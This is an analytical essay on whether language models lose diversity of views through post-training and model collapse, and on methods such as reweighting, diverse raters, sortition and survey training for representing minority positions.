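| Comparison | Base and post-trained versions of eight model families | Successive stages of post-training, and three base models | Successive stages of post-training in open models |

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) make the case against post-training. They asked each model for the best climate solution, wording the question 64 ways and taking 50 answers to each, and sorted the key terms into 48 topics. The odds that renewable energy came up were about 45 times as high in the larger post-trained models as in the small base models. Political and social approaches and alternative economic systems became less likely. On poverty, the odds of universal basic income rose about 27-fold, while those of landlord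 reform fell about 22-fold. These topics are closer to moral positions than trees are, since people who want landlord reform usually think something is unjust.

The poverty comparison was between small base models and larger post-trained ones, so size may explain part of the change. The study also uses the base model as its reference point, so it cannot detect any narrowing that happened during pretraining.

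Fortier and colleagues trace the uniformity of models' metaphors back to pretraining. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, answers were already very similar after training on demonstrations, before any preference data. Training a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them on the five test subjects, was enough to bring out a favourite image for four of the five. Base models produced varied metaphors when given a bare line to complete. But when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the line, the Llama base model compared time to a river 87% of the time, and the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared it to a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

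Parikh's results support both accounts. The largest Olmo model tested gave the common answer 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after training on demonstrations and 57% at the end of training. But in 68% of categories, the base model already assigned the common answer the highest probability among the leading answers, and training on demonstrations did not raise that figure. Some shared answers do appear later in training. When asked to pick any word, the base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after training on demonstrations it did so in 27 of 198.

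These findings are consistent if pretraining largely determines which answer is most common and post-training determines by how much. A base model that splits 60/40 between two answers and an assistant that splits 98/2 can give the same answer most often. A study of how often each answer appears would find a large change between them, while a study of only which answer comes first would find none. Peter and colleagues' odds ratios do not show whether the topics that became less common were already uncommon in the base models. If they were common, post-training introduced a new preference.

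Neither account shows that the human text is free of skew. If post-training did all the narrowing and a developer found a way to avoid it, the model would still express the 2% view only 2% of the time. Post-training could explain a fall from 2% to nearly nothing, but the fall from 20% to 2% happened before training began. The argument also counts against the claim that retained human data is enough, because if the damage comes after pretraining, keeping human text in the pretraining mix cannot prevent it. The developer would need to change the demonstrations and the ratings.

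The evidence doesn't establish that the corpus caused the uniformity either. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse pretraining corpora in detail, and in a preliminary check they found that frequency in the corpus could not by itself predict which image a model would favour.

### How long collapse would take

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked how long the most extreme collapse would take. They use a simple model, a histogram of $N$ possible outputs. In each round, a developer draws $D$ samples from the histogram and replaces it with the frequencies in the sample. An output that one round misses can never return, so the process must end with a single output. The expected number of rounds before that happens is proportional to

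$$D\,H[p^{(0)}]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. If all outputs start equally likely, the expected number is about $D\log N$. With a billion samples a round, total collapse would take billions of rounds, even though this process retains no human text at all. Taken at face value, the model implies that total collapse poses virtually no present threat.

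Schaeffer and colleagues treat the speed at which rare content disappears as a separate matter, but the same model can be used to estimate it. A position that starts with 1,000 samples out of a billion has practically no chance of disappearing within 100 rounds, while one that starts with ten has about an 82% chance. Random sampling therefore threatens positions with a handful of documents and does almost no harm to the rest. This supports the defenders' case better than the argument about total collapse does.

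The histogram model leaves out human preferences, which reduce diversity much faster than chance does, as in the earlier example of curation without human text. Real models also do not copy frequencies exactly. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse, whereas in the histogram model a larger $D$ always delays collapse.

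An average over many runs can also hide a loss of diversity that happens in every run. In the histogram, a position's expected share never changes, because sampling errors average out to zero. But in every individual sequence of models, the position eventually either disappears or becomes the only one left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by single sequences, since a developer can afford to train only one.

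Retaining human text allows a lost position to come back. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and concludes that a model collapses only if unstable sources contaminate its data. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can remain stable if the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources. Jarvis and colleagues, who worry about collapse, acknowledge that a 2025 paper by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues is evidence that models can stabilise after some number of generations.

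### Communities with little real text

Jarvis and colleagues reply that these reassurances assume plenty of real data, which many communities do not have. They expect the amount of machine-written text in a language to follow the number of people who use it, because generating text is cheap, while the amount of human text follows wealth and access. Suppose two languages have equally many speakers and ten million machine-written pages each. If people have written a billion pages in the first and ten million in the second, machine-written text makes up about 1% of the first and half of the second. The combined corpus is still 98% human-written, but a position in the second language is guaranteed only half the share it has in that language's human text.

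Adding real text is also expensive. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying for the writing in a training set, even at low wages, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Communities that cannot pay may use models to generate text in their own language to stay visible, which further lowers the share of human-written text.

The mechanism is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. They call their GPT-2 demonstration preliminary, and they report its sample sizes inconsistently, with 15,000 sentences per language and 5,000 generated samples in the figure caption but 16,000 and 2,000 in the text. GPT-2 also learned mainly from English pages, so its difficulty with Albanian partly reflects one model's training and not the position of Albanian in a multilingual corpus. They also cite an experiment by Ze Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2 came to favour right-leaning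 media after repeated fine-tuning that started from a balanced set of American news. That result suggests a loop can add a lean that the starting data lacked, though it concerns a small model that the researchers allowed to collapse.

Jarvis and colleagues consider several opposing views, including that self-training loops might improve what models write. True statements agree with one another while false ones differ, so models might lose errors over successive generations. This argument does not apply to moral positions. For example, the expectation that couples have their parents' consent to marry is rare in English text because few people who hold it write in English, so its rarity is not evidence that it is wrong.

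Their more important concession is that enough real data holds models at the first generation's level of bias. A defender who compares each model with the human text would call that success, while a critic who compares the model with the population would say it makes the first generation's shortfall permanent. Further experiments on self-training loops cannot settle this, because both sides expect the last generation to resemble the first. The two sides would have to compare the first generation with the people whose views are at stake, and agree on whether the text or the population is the right standard.

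### Which kind of protection each argument secures

The arguments differ in which of the three standards of protection they meet.

| Argument | Expressing the position on request | A fair share of unprompted answers | The holders' own terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small share is still a lot of text | Yes, if the text is ample | No | Only if holders wrote the text |
| Users can steer | Often, for well-documented groups | No, because few users are likely to steer | Not reliably |
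| Post-training does the narrowing | Plausibly, since the ability may survive | The corpus share at best, once developers fix post-training | No bearing |
| Collapse is slow or avoidable | Yes, except where very little text exists | The corpus share, if raters are indifferent | As well as the human text does |

The defenders therefore have a strong case that retained human data keeps a model able to express a position when asked. Their case that it also gives each position a fair share of the model's answers is stronger for some positions than for others. If answers matched the corpus share, the Amish objection to insurance would appear about as often as it should, but support for parental consent to marriage would appear far too rarely, even if all four arguments were sound.

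## Changing the human data and choosing what it should represent

Keeping human text in the training data keeps a model expressing each position as often as that text does. A developer who wants the model to support parental consent to marriage as often as people do therefore has to change the human data. The developer can count some documents more than once, pay new people to rate answers, choose raters by lottery from an existing pool, or train on survey results. Each method requires the developer to decide whose views the data should represent and in what proportion.

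### Giving rare documents more weight

Reweighting gives each existing document that expresses a rare view a weight above one, so that it counts several times in training. In the running example, 2% of the text that takes a side expresses a view that 20% of people hold. A weight of 12.25 changes the odds from 2:98 to 1:4, which raises the view's share to 20%.

The cost is a loss of precision. Statisticians measure it with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would give equally precise estimates. For weights $w_i$ it is

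$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the weights lift a view from share $q$ to share $Q$, the fraction of the sample that remains is

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{Q^2}{q}+\dfrac{(1-Q)^2}{1-q}}$$

Reweighting documents to raise a view's share from 2% to 20% reduces the effective sample size to about 38% of the original. Raising it from 0.1% to 20% requires weighting that view's documents about 250 times as heavily as the others and reduces the effective sample size to about 2.5%, so a million documents on the question would have an effective sample size of about 25,000.

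A developer with a very large corpus might accept that loss, but the repetition is harder to accept. Suppose 1,000 of the million documents express the view and 20 people wrote them all. After reweighting, each of those people would supply 1% of the training text on the question, including their turns of phrase and their opinions on other subjects. The formula overstates how much information those 1,000 documents provide because it treats every document as independent.

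The developer also has to find the documents that express a minority view. Suppose a view appears in 2% of documents, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others. Just under half of the flagged documents then express the view. If the developer gives the flagged documents more weight, so that they make up 20% of the text, only about 10% of the text expresses the view.

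Reweighting the human text also does not directly change the synthetic part of the mix. Suppose a developer wants 20% of the model's answers to express the view and reweights the human text to that share. With $\lambda=1$ and raters who still give the view half the weight of its rival when they choose among many answers, the view's share of the model's answers settles near 13.7%. To reach 20%, the developer would have to weight the human text until the view made up about 29% of it. At $\lambda=9$ the share settles near 3.7%, and it would reach 20% only if every human document on the question expressed the view.

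### Recruiting a wider range of raters

New ratings can come from people whom earlier datasets missed. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The samples from the United States and Britain, about 300 people each, matched the national census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the team ran 33 national studies so that the countries with the most active workers would not dominate.

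Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with language models. Two were on any subject, two on something that mattered to the participant's values, and two on something people in their community would disagree about. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Participants received no instructions about what made an answer good, whereas OpenAI gave such instructions to its InstructGPT contractors. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to the participant's profile.

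The invitation to discuss values worked, in that conversations about abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict were more common when participants had chosen a controversial subject. Model rankings also depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But with random samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten models was mostly noise, so some of these regional shifts may be noise too.

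The team also simulated letting a small group pick one model for everybody. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the wider population liked less. A group of 100 White Americans chose slightly better for the American population as a whole than a representative group of 100 Americans, but its choice left non-White participants worse off. Even the best choice left many people unsatisfied, since the most popular model in the American sample came first in only 45% of the comparisons that included it.

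The sample is still skewed. Everyone spoke English and did paid online tasks, and participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Their survey answers also complicate matching models to people's values. On average, participants rated the importance of a model being aligned with values at 54 out of 100, but their ratings varied widely. They agreed much more that factual accuracy mattered.

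### Why ordinary candidate answers hide disagreement

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. If a model expresses a view in 2% of its answers, about 8% of sets of four independent answers will include it. Ratings of the other 92% give no information about how many raters would have preferred that view.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2026 study done at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this problem by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four possible answers. For most requests, the researchers edited two of the answers to represent opposite ends of one axis of the cultural map, such as traditional and secular-rational values, and a third to be balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer. In every country, people's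 choices spread over all four quadrants of the map.

The researchers then gave 21 models the same requests and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant, which contained only 41% of people's scores. The two sets of scores are not quite comparable, because people chose from answers written to represent the extremes, while the models wrote freely. The models' lean towards that quadrant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

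Sets of four answers from one model included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, did not reliably increase these figures, because answers can differ in wording but express the same values. Asking a model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

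They tested the effect on training with three datasets built from PRISM's opening messages. The first kept PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the second used answers sampled independently from a single Llama model, and the third used answers that the same model produced with the new method. GPT-4o labelled the data as a rater who always preferred one value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two datasets beat the untuned model on that value little more often than chance, while those fine-tuned on the third won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o also judged the results, the experiment shows that the preference became learnable, but not that real raters would agree with the outcome.

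The team then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset in which people chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation. Three of the four answers in the opening turn came from negatively correlated sampling. The dataset differs a good deal from earlier ones in size and make-up.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
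| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical (median) comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

When ten or more raters judge the same prompt, a researcher can see whether the question divides people. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in their own words.

In the earlier calculation with representative raters, always showing both sides raised the share at which the view settles from 1.26% to 11% when $\lambda=1$. Reweighting the human text so that the view makes up 20% of it, matching its share of the population, also falls short of that share on its own. With both corrections, the loop settles at 20% for any $\lambda$.

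The method still depends on the values the model produces when prompted for variety. It may offer the best-known alternatives, as models did when Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and never produce a religious objection to insurance. A model also writes the answer meant to express traditional views, so a rater who holds those views may be choosing the least bad imitation of them. The written explanations in Community Alignment are a better source for how such people would argue.

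### Selecting raters by lot

Citizens' assemblies often use sortition, choosing members by lot within quotas that make the group resemble the public. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied sortition to PRISM, with quotas set to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas within a 10% tolerance had 145 members, from a pool of 1,394.

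Many different panels can meet a set of quotas. The algorithm assigns each possible panel a probability so that the person least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. Rater $i$ ends up with a known chance of selection, $\pi_i$. A developer can then draw one panel and train only on its ratings, or keep everyone's ratings and use the chances as weights:

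$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{145}\sum_{i}\pi_i L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the average training loss on rater $i$'s comparisons. This weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels that the lottery might draw.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama base models of three sizes and tested them against 75 rules that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each rule and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. Each version's score is the average number of the other four versions it outranked.

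| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. The panel's model beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted model beat it in only 52.0%. The weighted model's training objective is the panel's objective averaged over the whole lottery, so if the quotas caused the panel's advantage, one would expect weighting to capture more of it. The panel's win rate is therefore weaker evidence for sortition than it first appears.

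Two other causes are plausible. The experiment used only one panel, so the lottery may have happened to draw 145 raters whose tastes matched the 75 rules. The panel's model also saw its data more often. All versions trained for the same number of steps, so it saw each pair about 20 times, while the unweighted model saw each pair twice. When the researchers cut the panel's training so that its model's parameters changed by about as much as the others', the order held and the gaps shrank a little, but that model still saw each pair about 12 times. None of the five versions used a panel of 145 people picked at random without quotas, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

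Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, because the researchers let people elsewhere fill American quotas. A British Protestant could therefore stand in for an American one, although the two may well disagree about abortion or guns. The test also rewards agreement with rules that a public voted on, and it can't show whether a position that one panel member in five held survived the training.

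### Training on survey answers

Surveys already record how many people hold a view, so a developer could train on them directly. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried this with a small budget. They described 63 groups, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, to three models and asked the World Values Survey's ten-point question about the importance of God. They measured the error as the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's, divided by nine, the largest possible distance. In that American group, 37% of people had answered 10, while Bielik, a Polish model, answered 5 about 90% of the time, which gave an error of 0.365.

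No model did best on its own country or the nearest available substitute. Qwen3, from China, had its largest average error on Chinese groups (0.436), because it gave fairly religious answers for a mostly secular population.

The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik on the five groups it represented worst, all of them American. They used 1,180 questions and answers on subjects other than religion, and training took under 15 minutes. The error on the religion question fell by 16.8% on average, and all five groups improved. But after training, the five worst groups were all elderly Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved the bias from one population to another. They tested only one survey question, so the result does not show how the model's answers about divorce or family duty changed.

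A further concern is that the researchers trained the model on only each group's most common answer to each question. If 80% of a group held one view and 20% held the opposing view, the training data included only the majority's view. Such data can teach a model the typical views of elderly Chinese women while leaving out the women who disagree.

Variety fell even when Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained models on individuals' answers in *Aligned but Flattened*. They fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They scored alignment as the similarity between a respondent's real answer and the model's answer when playing that respondent, and diversity as the dissimilarity between a model's answers for people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9 on diversity.

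Fine-tuning raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 for every model. For one version of Gemma 2, it fell to 0.5, so the model gave nearly the same answers whichever country it was simulating. The diversity score compares countries, but another measure suggests that disagreement within countries also fell. The number of different options in use averaged 3.61 among real respondents, compared with just over two for the models before fine-tuning and close to one afterwards.

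The way researchers score alignment can reward this flattening. If a group splits 80/20 on a question with two unordered options, a model that always gives the majority's answer matches a randomly chosen member 80% of the time. A model that reproduces the split matches only 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), so it scores lower even though it preserves the minority view. The fine-tuned models did choose the most common human answer more often than people do.

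That arithmetic explains why the scores rose but not why the variety fell, because the training objective favours reproducing the split. Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest, as a likely but unproven explanation, that training favours simple solutions and compresses many cultures into a small set of active neurons. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains on survey data should compare whole distributions of answers, both within and between countries.

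### Choosing a target

These methods could all work as intended and still be used to pursue different results, because a developer can aim for at least three targets.

If the target is population shares, a view that 20% of people hold appears in 20% of relevant answers. The developer has to choose the population, such as one country's or the world's. The shares also appear only across many answers, so a user who asks once may get a minority view or never learn that one exists.

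With equal standing, every position gets the same share, however many people hold it. This protects small groups, but the result depends on how one counts positions. If two views on divorce each get half the answers, splitting one into a strict and a lenient version reduces the other's share to a third.

Inclusion requires each answer to a contested question to mention every reasonable view. It avoids arguments about what share each view should get, but someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. The answers may also not suit users. For example, a woman who asks what to do about her widowed father may want advice but get a list of opinions.

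| Target | View that 20% hold, with one rival | View that 0.1% hold, with one rival | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 20% of answers | 0.1% of answers | Which population to count |
| Equal standing | 50% of answers | 50% of answers | What counts as one position |
| Inclusion | Every answer, if reasonable | Every answer, if reasonable | Which views are reasonable |

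The targets also differ in how much they require of the human text. Reweighting to raise a view's share from 2% to 50% would leave about 8% of the effective sample, and raising it from 0.1% to 50% would leave 0.4%. Inclusion requires less, because the model only has to be able to express the view, and that ability is what retained human text protects best.

What the human data should represent depends partly on why developers consult people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. Raters may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to settle a question on the public's behalf, as a panel that represents it.

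Coyne also distinguishes a diverse pool, which covers a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative pool, which includes groups roughly in proportion to their numbers. A developer who only wants raters to extend its own judgement needs neither. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers to select raters. A developer who wants to learn what a community thinks normally needs a representative pool. A diverse pool is better for learning whether something causes harm, because the people at risk may notice harms that others miss, and a proportional sample might include hardly any of them. If the raters' judgements are meant to carry authority, the developer needs a random, representative panel, perhaps with extra influence for small groups.

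PRISM contains both kinds of pool. Its American and British samples are roughly representative, while its other participants add diversity without matching any population. The sortition experiment imitates a panel with authority, but its raters had only scored the answers they liked and had not been asked to decide anything for other Americans. Coyne argues that a panel gains authority only if the developer also agrees to be bound by its decisions. A company that advertises public input but keeps the final say could appear to hand over responsibility that it still has.

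Coyne recommends extension or authority rather than evidence for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles them. Many disputes about divorce or euthanasia fit that description for someone who thinks they have no correct answer. A Catholic or a utilitarian may think they do have one, and would then see no reason for a model's answers to follow a count of opinions. Such a person can still accept population shares as a fair way to share a public tool, but not as a guide to what is right.

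### Values that conflict with human rights

A target based on what people believe will sometimes include beliefs that harm others. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) put World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen, and measured how closely the answers resembled those of WEIRD countries. GPT-3.5's answers were the closest and BLOOM's the furthest. Three models then judged whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or with regional charters from South-East Asia, the Arab states and Africa. The less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights, especially on gender and equality. Some models agreed, for example, that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man" and that "a husband should always know where his wife is".

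The difference is small, and five models are too few to show that it comes from their values. The models also differ in age, size and post-training, and one with less training to refuse or soften answers would agree with harsh statements of every kind more often. The three judges (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) were among the models tested, although a manual check found the method 91% accurate.

People who want a fixed limit on what a model endorses can reply that the regional charters come from non-Western governments, so the limit is not simply a Western preference. Such a limit would also leave most moral differences alone, including those over fasting, lending at interest and care for parents. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar question about ratings, asking whether some feedback is illegitimate because it conflicts with other people's interests or the rater's own.

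People who want wider representation can reply that a national average represents a country's people poorly. Many women in the countries concerned reject the statements about husbands and wives, and adding their writing to the data would make a model both less WEIRD and more respectful of rights. They can also distinguish explaining a view from endorsing it. A model can explain the case for a husband's authority to a student who asks without recommending it to a wife who wants advice.

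One way to enforce a limit is to train a model against written principles (constitutional AI). Zhou and colleagues expect this to resolve the conflict only partly. The result would depend largely on how finely the model, or the people who check it, can tell positions apart. For example, the Universal Declaration requires that both spouses consent freely to a marriage. The belief that couples should also have their parents' blessing is compatible with that requirement, but the belief that parents may marry off a daughter against her will is not. A crude filter could easily remove both beliefs, even though a very large number of people hold the compatible one.
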